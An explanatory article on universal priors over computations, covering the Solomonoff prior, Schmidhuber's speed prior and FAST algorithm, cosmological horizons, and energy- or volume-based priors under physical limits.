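# Universal priors over computations when physics limits speed, reach or knowledge

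## What is a universal prior, and where can physics limit it?

A universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and that probability falls as the shortest such program gets longer. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) based the prior probability of a sequence of symbols on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Gács and Vitányi, in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, call him the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an individual object. His 1964 paper had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the exact mathematics around 1970 (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

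The mathematics of a universal prior sets no limit on time, memory or energy, and does not include distance. Physical computers have limited amounts of all three, and a physical observer receives signals from only part of the universe. Some of these limits change the prior itself, while others change only what someone can do with it.

### Strings, programs and machines

All data in this theory are bit strings, finite sequences of 0s and 1s. A fixed encoding turns weather records, photographs and telescope output into bit strings. Induction then becomes sequence prediction, which means finding the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.

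A program is a bit string too. It runs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for working memory, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A universal Turing machine can run any program, because it can take a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitate that machine. We choose one universal machine in advance and measure program length relative to it. A monotone machine is the convenient kind for prediction. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right, never erases its output, and may go on printing forever.

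A universal machine must detect where the description of the imitated machine ends and that machine's own input begins. A prefix-free code makes this possible because no codeword is the beginning of another, so the machine can find the end of each one without a separator. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one such code, which puts the string's length in binary before the string, and before that as many 1s as the length has digits, followed by a 0. The five-bit string 10110 becomes 111 0 101 10110. The three 1s give the number of digits in the length, 101 is binary for five, and the last five bits are the string itself. The overhead is slight for long strings, at only 41 extra bits for a million-bit description.

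If the input bits come from fair coin flips, the chance that they begin with a given n-bit program is 2^(−n). Prefix-free codes also ensure that the chances for all programs add up to at most one, because no sequence of flips can begin with two different programs from a prefix-free set.

### The Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) contrast a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, whose shortest program has to contain the digits themselves.

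K(x) depends on a single program. The Solomonoff prior, written M, counts them all. M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output starts with x when its input comes from fair coin flips:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

A program is minimal here if the machine has just read its last bit when it prints the last bit of x. Without that condition, the same program followed by different irrelevant bits would count many times. A program n bits longer than the shortest one contributes only 2^(−n) as much, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, warns against using that approximation for bit-by-bit prediction, where M does better.

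A toy machine shows the arithmetic. It is far from universal, with only three programs, all beginning with 1. It prints nothing if its input begins with 0. Suppose the data so far are 010, and the next bit turns out to be 1.

| Program | Output | Weight when data are 010 | Weight when data are 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 010101… for ever | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 010, then nothing more | 1/8 | 0 |
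| 111, then further bits | a copy of the further bits | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Total, M | | 25/64 | 33/128 |

Before the new bit arrives, the probability that it will be 1 is M(0101)/M(010) = 33/50 = 0.66. The probability that it will be 0 is 0.02, since only the copying program can print a 0 next. The remaining 0.32 belongs to the program 110, which will never print again. When the 1 arrives, Bayes' rule removes the programs that failed to print it and rescales the rest. The alternating program's share rises from 64% to 97%.

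Because of that missing 0.32, M is a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may fall below one, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). This loss is unavoidable on a universal machine, since some programs stop and others run forever without printing another bit. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, corrects for the loss by dividing at each step by the probability that remains, which raises the chance of a 1 to 33/34 in the toy case. Sterkenburg finds it strained to read the lost probability as the chance that the world ends, because if the framework really can encode anything, it can encode the end of the world as ordinary bits.

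### Dominance and the error bound

Let μ be any probability distribution over bit sequences that a program can compute, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. Then for every string x, up to a constant factor that does not depend on x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. It holds because M equals, again up to a constant, a weighted sum over all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, where each semimeasure ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). One term of the sum comes from μ, and the other terms cannot be negative, so the sum is at least as large as μ's term. Hutter states the theorem for all of these semimeasures, a wider class than the computable distributions. If K(μ) is 100 bits, M gives the data at least about 2^(−100) times the probability that μ gives them, however long the data are.

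M therefore learns quickly. Suppose first that a program of L bits prints an infinite sequence. M gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−L). That probability is the product of the probabilities M gave to each bit in turn, so the sum of their negative natural logarithms is at most L · ln 2. If M gave a bit probability a, its squared error on that bit is (1 − a)², which is at most −½ ln a. The squared errors over the whole sequence therefore total at most (ln 2 / 2) · L, or about 0.35 for each bit of the program.

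Solomonoff proved the corresponding theorem for random sources in 1978. If μ generates the data, then the expected sum of squared differences between M's probability for the next bit and the true one is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + a constant.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the main term is about 347 in total over infinitely many predictions. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of predictions on which M is wrong by ten percentage points or more is therefore at most about 34,700. The theorem requires the data to come from a computable μ, but μ need not be known and the bits need not be independent.

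The bound does not determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagines a questioner who asks about algebra until the errors are small and then switches to linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a longer program, and its larger K(μ) allows a new run of errors. Even on a sequence of all ones, the errors shrink unevenly. After n ones, the probability of a zero is about 2^(−K(n)). Rathmanner and Hutter note that a zero is therefore slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description.

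### What a change of machine costs

K and M both depend on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If a program of c bits lets machine U simulate machine V, then any program for V runs on U with those c bits in front. So complexity on U exceeds complexity on V by at most c, and M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V. The same argument works in the other direction with another constant. The theorem assumes only that both machines are universal, and its constants are the same for every string.

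The constant can be large. Even a remarkably short interpreter of 200 bits allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^60. This matters a great deal for the probability of one particular string, but hardly at all for long-run prediction, where 200 extra bits raise the error bound by only about 69. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They set such machines aside as unnatural, assuming that natural machines have short interpreters for one another, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Sterkenburg is more critical, noting that for any given string, two machines can be chosen to make the ratio of its two probabilities anything at all. The choice of prior causes more serious problems when actions depend on it. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement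 Learning* that unlucky or adversarial priors make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically.

### Why no computer can calculate M

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−length) whenever a new minimal program prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but we never know how much is left to add, because no general procedure can tell which of the programs that haven't yet printed x eventually will.

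No cleverer method could compute M, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and appending a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor fails to learn it because it never assigns the next bit a probability above one half. Since M learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can, M is uncomputable.

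The probability of the next bit is even harder to determine. It is a ratio of two numbers whose approximations only increase, so approximations of the ratio can move up or down. Anyone placing a bet must stop the calculation at some point, and if a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. A computer with unlimited time and memory would face the same obstacle, so this limit does not come from physics.

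### Light cones and the cosmological horizon

Of the limits that physics adds, the speed of light has the clearest geometry. An event is a point in space at a moment in time. Because no influence travels faster than light, an event's past light cone contains the events that could have affected it, and its future light cone contains the events it could affect. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so a solar flare that began one minute ago is outside the past light cone of an observer on Earth now and will enter the observer's past light cone in about seven minutes.

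Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, light from some events will never reach the Earth. The cosmological horizon, which cosmologists call the event horizon, is the boundary beyond which events can never affect a given observer. According to *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025), galaxies whose light reaches the Earth at a redshift of about 1.8, stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength, are crossing that boundary now. Telescopes receive light that left these galaxies billions of years ago, but the light leaving them today will never reach the Earth.

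Light can travel forever and still never reach some places. Suppose we measure distance on a grid that expands with space, and let a(t) be the size of the grid relative to its size today. In a small time dt, light covers a grid distance of c · dt / a(t). If the grid grows exponentially at a rate H, the total grid distance light will cover from now on is c/H, which is finite. *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons* gives the general condition for an event horizon, which is that light can travel only a finite distance during the lifetime of the universe. The horizon's location depends on the observer, so the inhabitants of a galaxy at redshift 1.8 would have a horizon of their own.

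The particle horizon is a different boundary, which encloses everything whose light has had time to reach the Earth since the universe began. In the model that Davis uses, it is now about 46 billion light years away. Many events beyond the event horizon take place in galaxies well inside the particle horizon.

### Three places for a physical limit

Suppose an astronomer uses a laptop to predict the next bit from a telescope. If a program needs 10^40 steps to print the data, the laptop is too slow to run it. The astronomer then has to approximate M, but the laptop's speed doesn't change the prior itself.

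The limit could instead apply to the imagined machine that computes the world, and this does change the prior. A hypothesis that takes 10^40 steps now gets less weight, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The speed prior, which lowers a program's weight in proportion to its running time, is one such prior. Using it requires some reason to think that worlds take little computation, and the limits of the astronomer's laptop don't provide one. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that, as far as he knows, nature does not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

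The telescope adds a different kind of limit, because it receives signals only from inside its past light cone. This reduces the set of facts that can ever affect the data, and therefore the set of hypotheses that evidence can be used to distinguish. It doesn't change the programs' weights or the laptop's computing power.

A single physical fact may enter at more than one of these points. The speed of light limits both how quickly the parts of a laptop can exchange signals and what the telescope receives. Neither limit supports the separate assumption that the speed of light also limits a machine that computes the world.

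### Data streams and world programs

M is a prior over data streams, and an observer's data are a small part of a universe. Lang explains that a program could print those data by computing the universe and storing the observer's location in space and time. A world program is a program that computes the history of a whole physical world, and an address is the extra bits that pick out one observer's data.

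A prior over hypotheses contains more information than the prior over data that it produces. In the discussion under the post, Lang gives an example with two hypotheses, ν₀ and ν₁, and a third, ν, which is an even mixture of them. One person gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. Another gives ν₀ and ν₁ a probability of 1/2 each and ν a probability of zero. Their forecasts agree for all possible data, because splitting the first person's 1/3 for ν equally between ν₀ and ν₁ raises each to 1/2. They still disagree about whether ν could be true, and no observation will settle that.

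The cosmological horizon produces the same situation, with worlds instead of mixtures. Suppose program A computes the entire universe, while program B computes a truncated world containing only what can ever affect the astronomer. With an address added, both programs print the same telescope data, now and at all later times. Both contribute to the same sum in M, and the forecast for the next bit depends on that sum.

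Under a prior over world programs, A and B are competing hypotheses. If B needs 20 extra bits to specify where the world stops, and their addresses are equally long, then A starts with odds of 2^20 to one, or about a million to one. A and B always give the data exactly the same probability, so by Bayes' rule, astronomical observations never change these odds.

Dominance and the error bound don't help here, because they concern the probabilities of data, which are the same under A and B. The invariance theorem still applies, but the answer now depends on its constant. On another universal machine, B might be the shorter program by 20 bits, which would make the odds about a million to one in favour of the truncated world. No observation could correct the odds on either machine.

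## How does a prior charge for computing time?

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so two programs of the same length that print the same data get the same weight, even if one takes a millisecond and the other takes 10^40 steps. Short programs can run for a very long time. The slowest five-state Turing machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), and this maximum grows faster than any computable function as the number of states rises. A speed prior gives slow programs less weight, and how much less depends on how it weighs steps of computation against bits of program length.

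### Levin complexity and the FAST algorithm

The usual rate of exchange comes from Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ time(p), over all programs p that print x.

Doubling a program's running time lowers its prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length. The 47 million steps of the five-state machine would therefore count as only about 25.5 extra bits.

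Unlike K, Kt is computable. We can run every program of length l for 2^(i−l) steps, first with i = 1, then with i = 2, and so on. The first i at which some program prints x is Kt(x), rounded up. The search always ends because one of the programs contains x and prints it.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, turns this search into a way of computing everything. In phase i, its algorithm FAST runs every program of length l up to i for 2^(i−l) steps and writes down all the outputs. Phase i + 1 starts again from the beginning and gives each program twice as many steps. A 3-bit program that needs 20 steps gets 16 in phase 7 and 32 in phase 8, so it first finishes in phase 8. This phase number equals the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, 3 + log₂ 20 or about 7.3, rounded up.

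FAST computes all computable strings side by side. It takes at most about 2^(l+1) times as long to produce a string as that string's fastest program would, where l is the program's length in bits. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the output. An algorithm that lists all bit strings in order of size needs about n · 2^n steps to reach a string of n ones, while FAST needs a number of steps proportional to n. But the constant factor is enormous for all but very short programs, reaching about 2.5 × 10^30 for a program of 100 bits.

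### From phases to probabilities

Schmidhuber's postulate concerns all the data that the most efficient method of computing everything cannot produce within time t. He proposes that the total prior probability of these data should be inversely proportional to t. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) weakens this to "at most inversely proportional".

His argument for it assumes that a deterministic computation generates our data, which is a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's that probabilities are computable. He then imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all universes on a computer with limited resources, and who would sensibly choose FAST. An observer inside one of these universes doesn't know which phase the computation has reached, but should think phases that need a lot of computation less likely than phases that need little. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber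 compares this to your own computer, where most data took microseconds to compute, a few files took hours, and very few took days.

These considerations favour some decline in probability as computing time t grows, but they don't single out 1/t. A programmer with limited resources could also have a willingness to run computations that fell as 1/t², or could refuse to run anything beyond a fixed time limit. The files on a laptop are also a sample of what people choose to compute, so they are weak evidence about universes.

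Given the postulate, the prior follows quickly. Let S_i(x) be the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x in phase i. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so each should have half the weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · S_i(x), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the speed prior, which Schmidhuber presented to learning theorists in *The Speed Prior* (2002) as an alternative to M. As i grows, S_i(x) approaches M(x), so using M is like drawing data from an infinitely late phase. Schmidhuber thinks a phase that uses unlimited resources should have probability zero.

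A sampling procedure named GUESS produces strings with the probabilities that S assigns:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another program bit, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the budget.
3. Stop as soon as the number of steps taken exceeds the budget.

The halving in step 2 gives equal time to the programs that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1. GUESS usually stops early, but its expected running time is infinite because a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so every value of i adds one step to the average.

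### What one program weighs

Suppose a program of l bits prints x in t steps. It first succeeds in phase i₀, which is l + log₂ t rounded up, and succeeds again in every later phase. Its total contribution to S(x) is therefore

2^(−l) · (2^(−i₀) + 2^(−i₀−1) + …) = 2 · 2^(−l) · 2^(−i₀).

Since 2^(−i₀) is roughly 2^(−l)/t, the contribution is 2^(−2l)/t, up to a factor of two.

In GUESS, a program's length l lowers its probability twice. The coin tosses must match all l bits, which has probability 2^(−l). Each bit also halves the time budget, so the budget must start at 2^l times the t steps the program needs, which has probability about 2^(−l)/t.

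Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count length once, so a program weighs 2^(−l)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. This variant also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, so the postulate doesn't determine how much length should count. If no program can print a string within t steps, every program that prints it takes longer and therefore weighs less than 2^(−l)/t. The terms 2^(−l) add up to at most one, so the string's total weight is at most 1/t.

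How a prior penalizes computing time can matter a good deal. Suppose program A has 100 bits and takes 2^60 steps to print the data, while program B has 120 bits and takes 2^30 steps.

| | M | 2016 variant | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | 2^(−l) | 2^(−l)/t | about 2^(−2l)/t |
| Program A | 2^(−100) | 2^(−160) | 2^(−260) |
| Program B | 2^(−120) | 2^(−150) | 2^(−270) |
| Heavier program | A, by 2^20 | B, by 2^10 | A, by 2^10 |

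B is 20 bits longer and about a billion (2^30) times faster. Under M, its speed makes no difference. Under the 2016 variant, halving the running time offsets one extra bit, so 20 extra bits require a speedup of 2^20, which B exceeds. Under S, the running time must fall to a quarter to offset each extra bit, so B would need a speedup of 2^40 and falls short by a factor of about a thousand.

The name "speed prior" is therefore a little misleading for S, which penalises length more heavily than M does. The example also shows that Schmidhuber's advice to predict whichever continuation gives the smallest Kt can disagree with S. If A and B predicted different next bits and no other programs mattered, minimising Kt would mean following B, which has a Levin cost of 150 compared with A's 160, but S would put more than 99.9% of the probability on A.

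A faster program eventually outweighs a shorter one if the shorter one's running time grows faster. Schmidhuber proved this for S, and Filan and colleagues proved it for their 2016 variant. Suppose A needs n³ steps to print n bits and B needs n², with lengths of 100 and 120 bits as before. The odds on A under S are then 2^40/n to one, so B overtakes A after 2^40 bits of data, about a trillion. B overtakes A after about a million bits under the 2016 variant, where the odds are 2^20/n to one, and never does under M.

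### How well do speed priors predict?

M makes a bounded total error on any computable source. For speed priors, the guarantees cover sources that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for n bits is at most some fixed power of n.

Filan and colleagues showed that, for deterministic sequences, the number of wrong predictions among the first n bits grows at most in proportion to log n under either speed prior. For any of the three priors, always predicting the likelier bit leads to at most −2 ln P errors, where P is the probability that the prior gives to the whole string. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence and takes n² steps for n bits, the bounds over the first 2^20 bits (about a million) are 139 errors for M, 194 for the 2016 variant and 333 for S. Over the first billion bits, M's bound remains 139, and the others rise to 222 and 360.

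Random sources separate the two speed priors. For the 2016 variant, let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each bit. The variant's expected loss exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L · D),

where D grows no faster than log n. It is enough that some program can compute the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Even for a fair coin, where L grows in proportion to n, the excess is at most of the order of √(n log n), which becomes negligible per prediction.

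The same proof fails for S, because S counts length twice. If a source gives a string x probability μ(x), the shortest program that prints x using that source needs about −log₂ μ(x) bits on top of the description of the source. Counting those bits once would give x a weight of about μ(x), apart from the charge for time, but counting them twice gives about μ(x)². For n fair coin flips, the proof then bounds the excess loss only by something proportional to n, which is no guarantee.

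Squaring could distort the forecasts as well as the bound. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the squared weights dominated the sum, the odds on heads would be 0.49 to 0.09, a probability of about 84%. This is a heuristic, since S sums over many other programs, but Filan and colleagues also suspect that their result for random sources fails for S. They left the question open.

Later work has used S but left questions about it open. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a version with a fixed program length that a computer can evaluate in finite time, but does not guarantee that this version converges to S. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) examines the probability that further search will find a shorter description of some data. This probability is approximately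 zero if the data come from S, which makes S the most conservative of the priors compared in that paper. Neither result concerns prediction of random sources.

### What it costs to compute them

Both speed priors are computable, which was much of the reason for introducing them. To approximate S(x), we run FAST for k phases and add up the contributions. All later phases together add at most 2^(−k). For a string x of n bits, S(x) is at least about 2^(−2n), so roughly 2n phases are enough, and Filan and colleagues obtain a running time exponential in n.

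Their own variant is harder to compute. It gives more weight to long programs, and a long program may need little more time than it takes to read its own bits. After k phases, the programs still missing could add as much as about 1/k, instead of 2^(−k). Making 1/k small compared with 2^(−n) takes about 2^n phases, so the time becomes doubly exponential. For a string of 20 bits, ignoring smaller factors, the bound for S is about 2^40 steps, or a trillion. For the variant it is about 2^(2^20), a number with more than 300,000 digits. These are upper bounds, and a better method might take fewer steps.

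If a program can print the sequence in polynomial time, S can be computed along that sequence in polynomial time, and the variant in exponential time. So the variant is harder to use, though it has the better prediction theorem.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose in advance how much time the source may take, and it can fail on sources that exceed this limit.

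### A slower machine can reverse the odds

For M, moving to another universal machine makes each program longer by a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. The slowdown is not guaranteed to be fixed, because an interpreter may need more and more steps for each step of the original program as the computation grows.

For example, the number of tapes affects how long a machine takes to check whether the two halves of an n-bit string are the same. With two tapes, it can copy one half to the second tape and compare the halves side by side in a number of steps proportional to n. With one tape, it has to carry information back and forth across the string, which takes about n² steps. Schmidhuber's 2003 paper recommends machines with several work tapes to avoid this slowdown.

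On a machine that squares running times, A takes 2^120 steps and B takes 2^60. The interpreter lengthens both programs equally, so we can ignore it. Under S, A then weighs 2^(−320) and B weighs 2^(−300). With the same programs and the same data, changing the machine has moved the odds from about a thousand to one in favour of A to a million to one in favour of B.

Schmidhuber wrote that if our universe was sampled by GUESS on some machine, the true distribution "is not essentially different" from the one we would estimate with our own machine. This holds if the two machines can simulate each other with a constant slowdown. He later argued that S still predicts well when the real computation is less efficient than ours, because S then gives the data at least a constant share of their true probability. This condition fails if the real computation runs on a machine much faster than our reference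 machine.

Changing the machine affects the prediction theorems less than it affects the odds. Squaring a running time only doubles its logarithm, so the number of errors on a polynomial-time sequence still grows no faster than log n. This is why Filan and colleagues need to assume only a polynomial slowdown between machines. The choice of machine therefore does little harm when a speed prior is used to forecast data. It is a harder problem than under M when the prior is used to compare two world programs that print the same data, because the size of the disagreement between machines now depends on how long the worlds run.

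### What a computable prior has to give up

Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument, which shows that M is uncomputable, also applies to every computable substitute. Putnam directed it at Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, we would like a universal predictor to be computable and to eventually learn every computable sequence, but no predictor can do both.

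The argument applies to S. If we approximate S at each step and append the less probable bit, we get a computable sequence that S never learns. Computing this sequence takes exponential time because approximating S does. The error bound shows why S fails to learn such a sequence. If printing n bits takes 2^(2n) steps, log₂ t grows by two for every new bit, and the bound on the number of errors rises faster than the number of predictions. A speed prior gives up the ability to learn computable sequences that take too long to compute. The proof that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time uses the same construction, with "polynomial-time" in place of "computable".

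Sterkenburg shows that it doesn't help to relax the second condition and ask only for forecasts that a computer can approximate from below, as it can M(x). Suppose a computer could approximate M's forecasts this way. It could then build a sequence by adding 1s and raising its estimate of M's probability for another 1 until the estimate passed one half. This must happen, because M learns the sequence of all 1s. The computer would then append a 0 and begin a new run of 1s. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence on which M gave the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often. But M learns every computable sequence, so no such approximation exists.

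Sven Neth used these facts in 2023 to argue that two defences of Solomonoff's theory don't work together, a dilemma that Sterkenburg summarises. Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and defenders reply that the effect of this choice disappears as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute M, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. But every computable approximation fails on a sequence built against it, and another approximation may learn that sequence. Two people who start from different approximations can therefore disagree forever, even on data from a computable source.

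*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors that stay within a fixed distance of a universal prior, averaged over data sampled from that prior. In a single environment, the worst such predictor can have an error that grows roughly as 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Twenty more bits therefore make the possible error about a million times larger. This happens because complex environments have so little weight in the average that a predictor can do badly in them with almost no effect on its average distance from the prior.

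Speed priors don't escape the dilemma, but what they give up is explicit. If two reference machines can simulate each other with a polynomial slowdown, the speed priors based on them will both learn every polynomial-time sequence, so the choice of machine eventually stops mattering for those sequences. There is no such guarantee for sequences that take longer to compute. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on whether the world can be computed quickly, which was the assumption behind the postulate.

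### How long will the universe last?

Schmidhuber drew several predictions about physics from S, including one about quantum randomness. The simplest is that the probability that our universe will last 2^n times as long as it has lasted so far is at most 2^(−n).

Suppose a program computes the universe's history at a steady rate, so that reaching age T takes c · T steps. The history's weight under S is then proportional to 1/T. A history 2^n times as long takes 2^n times as many steps, so its weight is smaller by that factor. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years, 1,024 times its present age, would be about 0.1%.

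Schmidhuber notes that the rate may not be steady. If later moments take more work than earlier ones, a long future is even less likely. For example, if the total number of steps grows as T², the probability of doubling in age is one quarter. His bound still holds then, but it fails if the early states were much harder to compute than the later ones and we are still in an early state. Suppose a program spent 1,000 times as many steps on preparation as on all of history since. If history so far took one unit of work, the total is 1,001 units, and reaching 1,024 times the present age would bring it to 2,024. The chance of lasting that long is 49%.

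This exception matters even if it seems unlikely, because S adds up all the programs that fit the data. If the program with the long preparation is as short as the steady one, its present weight is about a thousandth of the steady program's, but including it raises the chance of reaching 14 trillion years from 0.098% to 0.147%, above Schmidhuber's limit. To keep the limit, we would have to show that such programs are much longer than steady ones, or don't exist.

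An argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott also gives 2^(−n), without involving computation. If the present is a random moment in the universe's total lifetime, the chance that we are in the first 2^(−n) of it is 2^(−n). *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* points out that Gott's argument specifies a prior itself, so people can't use their own. Much the same is true of Schmidhuber's argument, because its forecast about duration follows from his postulate that probability declines as 1/t with computing time t. Had he postulated 1/t², a steady universe would have had a chance of 2^(−2n).

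The probability of longer histories falls because S, like M, is a semimeasure and loses some probability at every step. The forecast is about the end of the world only if we also assume, as Schmidhuber does, that the lost probability represents a universe that stops. If we instead divide by the remaining probability at each step, as Solomonoff did with M, the predicted end disappears, while the relative odds of a 0 and a 1 stay the same. Sterkenburg's objection to reading M's lost probability as the end of the world also applies to S, and it removes the whole prediction.

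Schmidhuber conceded that the prediction is not verifiable. Observation has hardly tested it, because under his rule the universe had only about a two-in-a-billion chance of ending in the quarter of a century since he published it.

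## Can energy, volume or signal delay replace program length and running time?

A speed prior counts the steps of an abstract machine, and another machine may take a different number of steps to do the same work. Joules, cubic metres and seconds don't depend on a programming language, so the choice of machine might matter less if a prior penalized each hypothesis for the energy it uses, the space it fills or the time its signals take.

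### What physics allows a computer

Four limits on computation have simple formulas.

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: least heat from erasing one bit | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature |
| Margolus–Levitin: most operations per second | 2E/(πħ) | 6 × 10^33 with one joule |
| Bekenstein: most bits in a sphere of radius R | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^42 for one kilogram within 10 cm |
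| Lloyd: most operations since the Big Bang | (t/t_P)² | about 10^120 |

Here T is temperature, E is energy, k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. t is the age of the universe, and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^(−44) seconds.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd obtained the last figure by applying the Margolus–Levitin limit to all the matter we could have received signals from. Matter of density ρ within a distance ct has energy of about ρc² · (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. For a universe near its critical density, where gravity just balances the expansion, this simplifies to (t/t_P)². The same matter could store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

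Lloyd gives two uncontroversial interpretations of the figure 10^120. It is the most operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed, and the fewest a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. The second interpretation matters for a world program. Under a prior that weights programs in inverse proportion to running time, running for 10^120 steps lowers a program's weight as much as adding about 399 bits to its length.

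Waiting would not raise the limit by much. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that in an accelerating universe, the cosmological horizon limits any observer to a finite amount of future computing, comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

### The smallest machine that emits a message

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, replaces the shortest program with the smallest machine. The complexity of a message x is

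C_V(x) = the smallest volume of any physical machine that emits x.

A device could emit photons, with a different frequency for each symbol. The definition doesn't use a universal machine, because the laws of physics determine which devices work. Özkural expects even the smallest device to be large compared with its message.

The matching prior gives a machine of volume V a weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ sets how quickly weight falls as volume grows. The probability of x is the total weight of the machines whose output starts with x, divided by the total weight of all machines that output anything. Özkural calls λ = 1 the unbiased choice and favours measuring volume in Planck units, but says a smaller λ may suit physics better.

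λ would have to be far smaller than 1. A Planck volume is about 4.2 × 10^(−105) cubic metres, so one cubic nanometre, enough for about fifty silicon atoms, contains 2.4 × 10^77 of them. With λ = 1, a machine one cubic nanometre larger than its rival starts with odds of e^(2.4 × 10^77) to one against it, and overturning those odds would take about 3 × 10^77 bits of evidence. A learner with this prior can't learn anything that takes a slightly larger machine to express.

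Suppose instead that we want one extra bit of memory to halve a machine's weight, as one extra bit of program does in the Solomonoff prior. If a memory cell takes up one cubic nanometre, λ must be ln 2 per cubic nanometre, or about 3 × 10^(−78) in Planck units. A denser kind of memory would need a different λ. The prior therefore still depends on a free choice, which largely replaces the earlier choice of universal machine.

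### Does the volume prior converge?

Özkural argues that the sums always converge because no machine can be larger than the observable universe. This is correct for a finite region with finite energy, since the Bekenstein limit allows only finitely many distinguishable machines there and each has a finite weight. But the largest machines can still have nearly all of the total weight.

In a toy world where a machine is a block of cells, each in one of two states, there are 2^V machines of volume V. If each has weight e^(−λV), their total weight is 2^V · e^(−λV) ≈ e^((0.693 − λ)V). With λ = 1, this total falls as V grows, so small machines have most of the weight. With λ = 0.5, it rises by about 21% with each extra cell. In a region of 1,000 cells, about 85% of the weight then belongs to machines within ten cells of the maximum size. Doubling the region would move that weight to machines near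 2,000 cells.

The same threshold is well known for programs. Tadaki (2008), in *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory*, sums 2^(−length/D) over all halting programs, where D acts as a temperature. The sum is finite for D up to 1 and infinite for larger D. Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, express this threshold as a minimum penalty of ln 2 per bit of length. Solomonoff's weights are exactly at the threshold, where the sum converges only because the programs are prefix-free. Özkural says that machines need no such condition, because infinity is not a concern in physics. Excluding infinity keeps the total finite, but it doesn't prevent the largest machines from dominating it.

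This problem affects the prior over messages less than the prior over machines. Suppose the smallest machine that emits x has V₀ cells, and that we can surround it with idle cells in any state. Then 2^(V − V₀) machines of volume V emit x. If λ is below the threshold, adding them up over the whole region gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−V₀), whatever λ is. Messages from small machines are still more probable, by a factor of two per cell, because a small machine can be padded in more ways. This argument is heuristic, since real surroundings would interfere with the machine. The prior over machines still fails, because it assigns nearly all the probability to the message coming from something that fills the available space. That would be a strong claim about unobserved regions, based entirely on counting.

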